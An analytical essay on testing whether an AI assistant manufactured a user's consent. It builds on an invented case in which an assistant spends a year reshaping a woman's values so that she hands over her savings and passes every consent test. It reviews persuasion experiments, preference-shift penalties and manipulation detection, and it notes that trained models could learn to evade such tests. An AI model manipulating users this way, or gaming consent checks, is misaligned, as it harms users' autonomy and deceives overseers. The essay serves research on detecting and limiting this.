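Suppose Maria's assistant talks to her every evening for a year instead of a week. It tells her nothing false, but by the end she has lost interest in the flat, admires bold investors and is proud of having become one. Then it asks for authority over her savings. She says yes whether it presents the choice as losses, as gains or as a table of figures. After a tester tells her everything the assistant did, she is grateful to the assistant. When a rival adviser reminds her of the flat, she says she has outgrown the idea. A year later, she is still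 glad she agreed.

Maria's consent passes all four tests, although many people would say that the assistant manufactured it. The tests fail together because they all rely on her judgement, and the assistant has changed the standards she judges by. Adding more tests of this kind won't catch cases like hers. Suppose that 100 agreements are manufactured, 20 of them by changing people's values as thoroughly as this. If each test independently catches half of the other 80, the four tests together will miss only 5 of those, but they will miss all 20 of the cases like Maria's.

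| Influence | Other wordings | Informed reflection | Rival adviser | Later endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Slanted wording** | Usually catches it | Often catches it | Often catches it | Seldom catches it |
| **Hidden fact** | Misses it | Catches it if the tester knows the fact | Catches it if the rival knows the fact | Catches it only if the fact comes out |
| **False belief** | Misses it | Catches it if the tester corrects the belief | Catches it if the rival can refute the belief | Catches it only if she learns the truth |
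| **Cultivated desire** | Misses it | Catches it only if she rejects the desire after learning its history | Catches it only if she still has an older aim to appeal to | Catches it only if the desire fades |

### Are the new values hers?

One reply is that the tests are right to pass Maria's consent. She now values bold investing, and her yes expresses that. People's values change all the time through friends, books and jobs, and if she had come to the same view after a year in a lively office, nobody would call her consent manufactured.

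This reply implies that an assistant manufactures her consent if it slants one sentence, but obtains authentic consent if it spends a year reshaping her values until they fit the request. It would be odd if a manipulator could make his conduct acceptable by doing more of it. The comparison with the office is still fair, though, and it suggests that the difference lies in how her values changed, as Christman and Mele thought when they argued that a desire's history matters.

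Philosophers who write about free will discuss an extreme version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls global manipulation, in which someone reprograms all or most of a person's mental states, typically by brain surgery, magic or brainwashing. Most people think the victim loses her free will. Ordinary manipulation, such as a guilt trip, leaves most of a person's values unchanged. Maria's year falls between the two, and few philosophers have explored how the two kinds of manipulation are connected.

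Training that rewards predicted approval could produce such a year without anyone planning it. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) described a similar worry that systems that recommend videos or posts might score better by making users' tastes more predictable. They thought it unclear whether this was happening in practice, but warned that AI systems with ongoing relationships with their users could become more persuasive.

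### How strong and how lasting is AI persuasion?

The experiments that tested AI against expert humans covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the results with those of people who chatted about something neutral. The AI systems moved people's ratings by about 13 points.

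| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Debaters who then practised against the AI were still 4.1 points behind it. They matched it only when the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, which cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Participants who could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity also gave about 15 pence more after talking to an AI than after talking to a professional canvasser.

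Most of the change in attitudes wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on a new donation decision. In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month.

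This is some comfort, because a cultivated desire that fades will eventually show up as regret. But Maria's assistant can talk to her again the next evening, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. Most studies measure opinions only once, right after a single exposure. *Talk2AI* (2026) is a dataset meant to fill this gap, with data from people who discussed one topic with the same AI model over four weeks.

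Opinions about policy also differ from values. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) is closer to Maria's case. In the study, 53 people rated how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for a more lenient view of acts a participant had rated above the midpoint and a stricter view of those rated below it. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the average rating of the acts it had defended fell from 7.5 before the conversation to 7.0 just after it and 6.8 at the follow-up. For the 26 people it had also pushed towards strictness, the average rating of the acts it had argued against rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7.

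The study is small, and drift in the ratings could explain its result. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people give them again, and the chatbot always argued towards the middle. Ratings in the control conversations barely changed on average, but they started near the middle, so upward and downward drift could have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled this explanation out. They also infer that the influence went unnoticed, because participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing or likeable than the neutral one. That is weak evidence, since people can notice that someone is trying to persuade them and still like that person.

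These experiments show that one conversation can have effects that last for weeks or months. None of them shows that a chatbot can replace a person's main aims, as Maria's assistant did in the invented year.

### Why a strong effect is not a sign of manipulation

Experiments on conspiracy theories suggest that a large and lasting change in belief is not evidence of manipulation. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), 2,193 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and rated it again after an AI had responded. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time to see which mattered.

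In the standard version, the AI used evidence to argue against the theory, and confidence in it fell by 10.9 points. Confidence fell by 9.1 points among people who knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and by 11.6 when the AI had instructions to inform people rather than persuade them. When the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning, confidence fell by only 3.8 points. In that version, the AI relied more on stories, analogies and emotional appeals, such as asking people to think of the victims of the 11 September attacks.

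In a second experiment, a single message written for the individual had about 79 per cent of the full dialogue's effect, so even a conversation wasn't essential. In the team's original experiments, published in 2024, the effect had persisted for two months.

The most plausible explanation for the change is that people heard good reasons to doubt what they believed. Announcing hidden intentions should have greatly weakened the change if those intentions had produced it, and an AI without facts should have done better if the cause had been warmth or flattery. Someone who has learned a relevant fact also has a reason to keep her new opinion for as long as she remembers that fact. The version that most resembled manipulation had the smallest effect, so a tester who looked only for large effects would have suspected the wrong AI.

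The experiment could detect only large differences between versions, so announcing the AI's aim may have weakened the effect by as much as 6 points. The instruction to avoid facts also removed several things at once, including sources and precise details. Besides, the study concerned beliefs, which evidence can show to be false, whereas no fact could show that Maria was mistaken to want a flat.

An argument full of facts can also be unfair. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and that people could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. They also cite other experiments in which researchers used AI to talk people into believing conspiracy theories.

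Lasting influence can make people better at judging for themselves. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a conversation with an AI made people more willing to accept that they might be wrong, and the effect had not detectably weakened after 14 days. This effect lasted as long as the changes Teng and colleagues measured, but few people would call it manipulation.

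### Judging the method instead of the answer

If neither Maria's answers nor the size of the effect can show whether her agreement was manufactured, a tester can check what the assistant did against philosophers' definitions of manipulation. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) rejects three common criteria and defends a fourth, but all four have counterexamples.

On one view, an influence is manipulative if it bypasses the person's reason, working without engaging their deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. But people accept most of what others tell them without deliberating. If a stranger tells Maria that her train leaves from platform four and she simply goes there, he has not manipulated her.

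Requiring manipulation to be covert would exclude nagging and Klenk's example of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies before a viewing. The buyers may know exactly what he is doing and still feel at home. Klenk also objects that this requirement makes victims partly responsible for protecting themselves by getting better at spotting tricks.

**Trickery.** According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the most influential account defines manipulation as an attempt to make someone violate what the manipulator regards as norms of belief, desire or emotion. This definition fits fraud well, but it doesn't clearly cover a shop owner who uses software to test versions of a web page and automatically keep whichever sells most. The winning page may pressure or mislead customers even though he never intended to trick anyone.

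**Indifference.** Klenk's criterion covers the shop owner, because his software chose the page for its effect and not to reveal reasons to customers. But a method chosen only for its effectiveness may still reveal reasons. In the charity experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to describe what individual donations achieve, because earlier research had found that this works. If what it said was true, donors learned something directly relevant to whether to give, and it seems harsh to call that manipulation.

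Klenk could answer that such an AI gives good reasons only by luck, since it would have used bad ones if they had worked better. That seems a fair criticism of the AI, but it doesn't show that the donors' decisions were flawed. Klenk also acknowledges a risk that his criterion will make all generative AI manipulative, in which case it couldn't distinguish one system from another.

Treating any one of the criteria as sufficient for manipulation would catch more cases but would also produce the false alarms of each. A tester also cannot apply the criteria by searching a transcript for suspicious phrases. Klenk's example is "you promised to give it to me!", which might be a guilt trip or a fair reminder.

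### Using both kinds of test

Klenk suggests detecting indifference by comparing what the system said with what it would have said if it had aimed to reveal reasons. This test is also counterfactual, but it concerns the assistant instead of Maria, so it can work even after her values have changed. An assistant that aimed to show her the reasons on both sides would have mentioned that the investments put her deposit at risk. It would not have needed to wait until she was worried about retirement before talking about losses.

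Evidence about the method can't replace evidence about the person, because a bad method may not change the person's decision. If Maria had decided to invest before the first conversation, the assistant's flattery would count against the assistant but not against her consent. Conversely, a conscientious surgeon who quotes only the survival figure, without thinking about its effect, may get a yes from a patient who would have refused after hearing the mortality figure. Changing the wording would reveal this, but reviewing his motives would not.

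Some researchers already measure how often a model uses manipulative techniques separately from how far it changes what people believe and do. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments that do this for public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India.

The two kinds of test fail in different cases, so they catch more together, but how much more depends on how a tester combines them. In the earlier example, the four tests caught 75 of the 100 manufactured agreements and none of the 20 thorough cases. Suppose a review of the method catches 80 per cent of manufactured agreements of either kind. Suppose also that the review wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the 900 authentic agreements, that the four tests as a group wrongly reject the same share, and that the review's mistakes are independent of the tests' mistakes.

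| Rule | Manufactured agreements caught | Thorough cases among them | Authentic agreements rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reject if either fails** | 95 | 16 | 171 |
| **Reject only if both fail** | 60 | 0 | 9 |

Only the stricter rule catches any of the thorough cases, but it also produces many more false fails. Those are tolerable if the only consequence of failing is that someone explains the choice again and asks for a fresh answer. But asking again would not help Maria after her year with the assistant, because she would still say yes. A tester could reasonably bar this assistant from handling her money, while leaving her free to make the same investments through a bank.

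## Can a consent test be built into an AI system?

Barring Maria's assistant from handling her money would not address how it has already changed her over the past year. Its makers could instead build a test into the system, or run one before release, to limit how far it influences people. They would first have to define influence precisely enough to measure it.

### A formula and its baseline

The simplest definition compares how often people agree after the assistant has done what it chose to do with how often they agree under some baseline:

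influence = P(yes | the assistant's behaviour) − P(yes | baseline)

Each P is the probability that a user agrees in that condition. The makers can estimate these probabilities by assigning users to conditions at random. They could then set a limit on influence, for example 50 percentage points.

Suppose that 80 per cent of users hand over their savings after a week of persuasion, compared with 45 per cent of those who only read a plain description of the plan and 20 per cent of those who have no conversation and can find the option only in a menu.

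| Baseline | Agreement under the baseline | Measured influence | Verdict with a 50-point limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain description** | 45% | 35 points | Passes |
| **No conversation** | 20% | 60 points | Fails |

The assistant behaves identically in both rows, so the verdict depends on the baseline. The 25-point difference between the two baselines is the effect of telling people clearly that the plan exists, which hardly anyone would call manipulation. The plain description is therefore the better baseline for judging the assistant's persuasion. A regulator who wants to know how much of the company's business exists only because the assistant brought up the plan should use the other baseline.

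Someone also has to write the plain description, and no wording is obviously neutral. If the company wrote a glowing description that 70 per cent of users accepted, it could report an influence of only 10 percentage points.

As with different wordings, the result is a net figure, so it does not show how many people the persuasion put off. It also does not show whether the assistant won people over with good reasons or bad ones.

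In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind ran into the baseline problem when it tested its Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people. About a third read a set of cards, and the rest talked to the model, which had a hidden goal. The cards were slanted too, so the experiment measured how much more a conversation moved people than one-sided reading did. In the health task, on invented food supplements, the cards looked like reviews from a focus group and were unusually persuasive. When the model had a goal but no instruction to manipulate, it was less likely than the cards to strengthen a preference people already had. By the formula, its influence on that measure was negative, although it might have looked persuasive compared with a neutral leaflet. The researchers acknowledge that the cards may partly explain why the model seemed least effective on health.

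### Penalising changes in what people want

The formula counts answers, but Maria's year with the assistant changed her aims. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to discourage such changes in software that chooses which posts or videos to show people.

In one method, researchers first train a model on records of what past users saw and chose, so that it can predict how users' tastes would change under a new recommender. They then compare those changes with "safe shifts", which are changes the designers have some reason to trust. One baseline is the user's initial tastes. Another is the tastes she would develop if the system showed her items at random, which stands in for having no recommender. During training, the recommender earns reward for items that suit the user's current tastes and for items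 that would have suited her under each baseline.

In a simulation, the penalty made a large difference. The figures below are total scores for how well the chosen items suited the users.

| Tastes used to judge the items | System without the penalty | System with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| **The user's tastes at the time** | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| **Her original tastes** | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| **Her tastes after random recommendations** | −1.09 | 4.57 |

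Without the penalty, the system steered users towards tastes that were easy to satisfy, and its choices had no value when judged by their original tastes. The penalty lowered the score on current tastes by about 30 per cent. But the users were simulated, and their tastes changed according to a rule the researchers chose. Nobody can observe real users' tastes directly, so the method needs an assumption about how tastes lead to choices. It also needs enough varied data to predict how an untried system would change those tastes.

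Under this approach, the makers of Maria's assistant would score a transfer partly by what she would have thought of it before the year began. A transfer that put the deposit for her flat at risk would score badly, even if she is pleased with it now. This would catch the case that passed all four tests of her answers. But it could also penalise the assistant for telling her something that gave her a good reason to change her plans.

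Using Maria's original aims as the baseline treats every change as suspect, although people's aims also change without an AI system, often for the better. The other baseline, the aims she would have had without the system, requires someone to decide what "without the system" means. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, ask whether a recommender should be compared with random items, the newest items first, a competitor's product or no platform at all. The choice is no easier for an assistant. Maria might have spent the year with an assistant that spoke only when asked, with another company's assistant, or with none, and she might have ended the year with different aims in each case.

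### Which Maria should the system serve?

When a user's preferences change over time, an AI system has to decide which of them to judge its actions by. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) compares eight ways to do this and concludes that each either tends to encourage undesirable influence on the user or makes the system too cautious to be much use.

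| Whose preferences count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| **Hers at each moment** | The system gains by turning her into someone easier to please |
| **Hers at the end** | What she wanted earlier counts for nothing |
| **Hers at the start** | The system holds her to old aims after she has good reason to drop them |
| **Those she would have had without the system** | The system gets no credit for helping her do better than that, and may still influence her badly |
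| **Those of every version of her that could exist** | Often the system may do nothing at all |

Their example for the first row is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one, but this turns him into a believer, and it gains 100 points for each one after that. The system is ahead by the third, so training that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment will favour converting him.

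Judging by a person's starting preferences can also harm them, although it looks safer. Derek, for example, wants most of all to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A system that serves his starting preferences will talk him into becoming a poet and keep him in that life after he has come to loathe it.

Under the rule in the last row, the system may act only if every possible version of the person would find the result at least as good as inaction. Maria the saver and Maria the investor disagree about risking the deposit, so the assistant would have to leave it alone, which is probably right for her savings. But the rule also gives a veto to versions of a person that only manipulation would produce, so the believing Bob could block a change that the original Bob would welcome.

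Rewarding an assistant for consent that passes a test would amount to judging it by the person's preferences at the end. Carroll and colleagues liken this objective to the standard way of training language models, in which people compare finished answers and the model learns to produce what they prefer. They warn that it can encourage flattery and hiding information. An assistant trained to get agreement that survives rewording, reflection and a year's hindsight might learn to avoid slanted sentences, which testers often catch, and instead spend a year changing people's values, which testers don't catch. If it also wrote the plain description, it could lower its measured influence by making that description more persuasive. The makers can reduce these risks by keeping the test out of training and having someone else run it. Even then, if they discard every version that fails and keep adjusting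 until one passes, they may select for the same behaviour more slowly.

### Removing the reward for influence

A different approach tries to ensure that the system gains nothing by causing changes in a person, while leaving the changes themselves alone. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) mark some parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say how they should be and easy to do harm by deliberately changing them. They then train the system only on the effects of its actions that do not pass through the delicate parts.

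Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary agent does so and collects the 10. Farquhar and colleagues treat the person's position as delicate and calculate the reward of each action as if he were still on the path. The short path then appears to be worth nothing, so the agent takes the long one. If he falls in for some other reason, the agent will take the short path.

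In Maria's case, the assistant would get credit for a yes only if she would also have given it with the aims she would have had if the assistant had not changed them. To calculate that, the makers need a default, such as the behaviour of an assistant they already trust, and a causal model of how conversations affect her aims and how her aims affect her answers. Experiments alone cannot supply the model. A year of evenings has hundreds of steps, and Farquhar and colleagues explain that, for effects that take more than one step, the part that passes through the delicate state cannot be separated out without further assumptions.

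The makers also have to decide which parts of Maria's mind are delicate. If they include her beliefs, the assistant gets no credit for explaining the fees. If they include only her aims, the assistant may still change her aims by choosing which true facts to tell her, as long as it is rewarded for the facts. I suspect this is the main obstacle to using the method for consent, because information is supposed to affect what a person decides and often changes what she wants as well.

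A system can do harm by accident even when it has no incentive to. In a simulated recommender, the method slowed the drift in users' tastes with little loss of accuracy. But tastes drifted somewhat even when recommendations were random, because the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw. Similarly, an assistant with nothing to gain from changing Maria could make her bolder just by talking about investments every evening.

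### Looking for manipulation itself

Carroll and colleagues (2023) describe manipulation by AI systems in terms of four elements, each of which a developer might try to check.

- An incentive exists if changing the person's mind or behaviour increases the system's reward in training. A system may have an incentive and never act on it.
- Intent means that the system behaves as if it were planning to bring about the change. One possible check is to alter what works and see whether the system adapts. If Maria's assistant met simulated users who agreed more readily after hearing about gains, and it soon stopped mentioning losses, it was probably choosing its words for their effect.
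- Covertness is the extent to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Asking her may not settle this, because people tend to say that they noticed a trick once somebody mentions one.
- Harm requires a comparison with how she would otherwise have fared, which brings back the baseline.

The DeepMind researchers looked for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt, false promises and a false sense of urgency, which are easier to count. The list came from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), which defines manipulative output as output that exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to damage a person's decision-making. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the line is hard to draw in practice, since a fitness coach may cite sound evidence about exercise and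 shame a client about his body in the same session.

A second language model checked every response in the public policy conversations for the cues. It found them in 30.3 per cent of responses when Gemini was told to use them, and in 8.8 per cent when Gemini had only a hidden goal and was told not to deceive anyone. The two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed participants' views or actions on public policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, and maligning other people with more. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting. Still, the results give a developer little reason to assume that a system that uses fewer cues has less influence.

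Counting cues in single responses would probably also miss much of what Maria's assistant did. Its talk of losses might count as an appeal to fear, but its timing is visible only across several evenings. A result from one country also may not hold in another. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

Developers can also point out manipulative tactics to people during a conversation, much as the wardens did. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that does this. Across eight topics, participants' beliefs moved towards the one the AI was promoting by an average of 15.3 points on a 100-point scale without the interface and 3.3 points with it. Individual changes had a standard deviation of over 22 points in both groups, so the small average does not mean that nearly everyone's beliefs stayed the same.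 The interface did not affect how confident people were in their final beliefs. As with the earlier warnings, a developer would still need to know whether it also makes people discount honest advice.

### Rules for the assistant, and whether it follows them

Some developers publish rules for how their models should treat people. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks its models to be helpful while avoiding actions that are "unsafe, unethical, or deceptive". OpenAI's Model Spec also refers to manipulation or related ideas, according to the DeepMind researchers.

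A rule against deception would not protect Maria, because her assistant told her nothing false. She might be protected by a rule that an assistant should never influence someone in a way they would object to if they learned about it. This is close to Christman's test, except that the assistant applies it before speaking. The rule doesn't require a definition of manipulation, and the assistant only has to predict whether the person would object.

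The rule has to specify whether a person's original or current reaction counts. After a year of encouragement, Maria is grateful for everything the assistant did, so a rule based on her predicted reaction now would permit all of it. The assistant would have to predict how she would have reacted at the start, and such predictions can be as unreliable as the simulated people were.

Asking Maria at the start would be simpler. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a social network could ask people how much time they want to spend on it next month, and have its recommender respect the answer. Maria's assistant could ask on the first day whether she wants it to raise the subject of her savings, and whether it may try to change her mind about the flat. The year of conversations that followed could not have shaped her answers. She may answer carelessly, since people click through settings, and a company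 that earns a fee on investments has a motive to word the question so that she says yes. But if she said no, anyone reading the transcripts could see whether the assistant obeyed.

Publishing a rule does not show that a model follows it. Anthropic says its constitution directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but also that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere" to the constitution's ideals. The DeepMind figures do not measure compliance in ordinary use either, because the researchers gave Gemini a hidden goal in both versions. An outside tester could measure compliance by randomly sampling ordinary conversations about decisions such as Maria's, with no hidden goal, and counting how often the model broke its developer's rules.

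### The counterfactual in European law

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act puts a counterfactual test into law by prohibiting certain manipulative systems. The European Parliament's draft of June 2023, quoted in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023), covered subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. The technique had to cause the person to take a decision that they "would not have otherwise taken", in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The Act as adopted in 2024 keeps this test.

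The meaning of "otherwise" depends on the baseline. In the invented example, at least 35 of every 100 users made a decision they would not have made after a plain description, and at least 60 made one they would not have made without any conversation. The wording seems to favour the first comparison, because the decision has to result from the impaired ability to decide, not merely from the offer. An experiment could support such a finding about users in general, but not about Maria herself. The draft also applied to the distorted behaviour of a group.

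Article 5 is a poor test of consent on its own because it requires significant harm. If Maria's investments do well, the assistant may have caused her no significant harm, even though it manufactured her agreement. Partly for this reason, the DeepMind researchers decided to measure manipulative behaviour as well as its results.

Franklin and colleagues objected instead that the draft protected people's behaviour but not their preferences. A system could change what someone wants now and affect what she does only much later, when the connection is hard to prove. Maria's year fits this description. A regulator could reply that handing over her savings is behaviour, whenever it happens, but he would have to trace it back through twelve months of conversations. A ban on distorting preferences would spare him that task, but he would then have to say which changes in what people want are distortions.

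They also propose that an informed decision requires comprehension, accurate information, freedom from manipulation, and an understanding of how the AI influenced the person. The third condition doesn't help decide whether manipulation took place. The fourth is easier to check, since someone can ask Maria to explain how the assistant persuaded her. She probably could not have explained it after the first week. After the year, once a tester has told her everything, she can explain it perfectly and is still glad.
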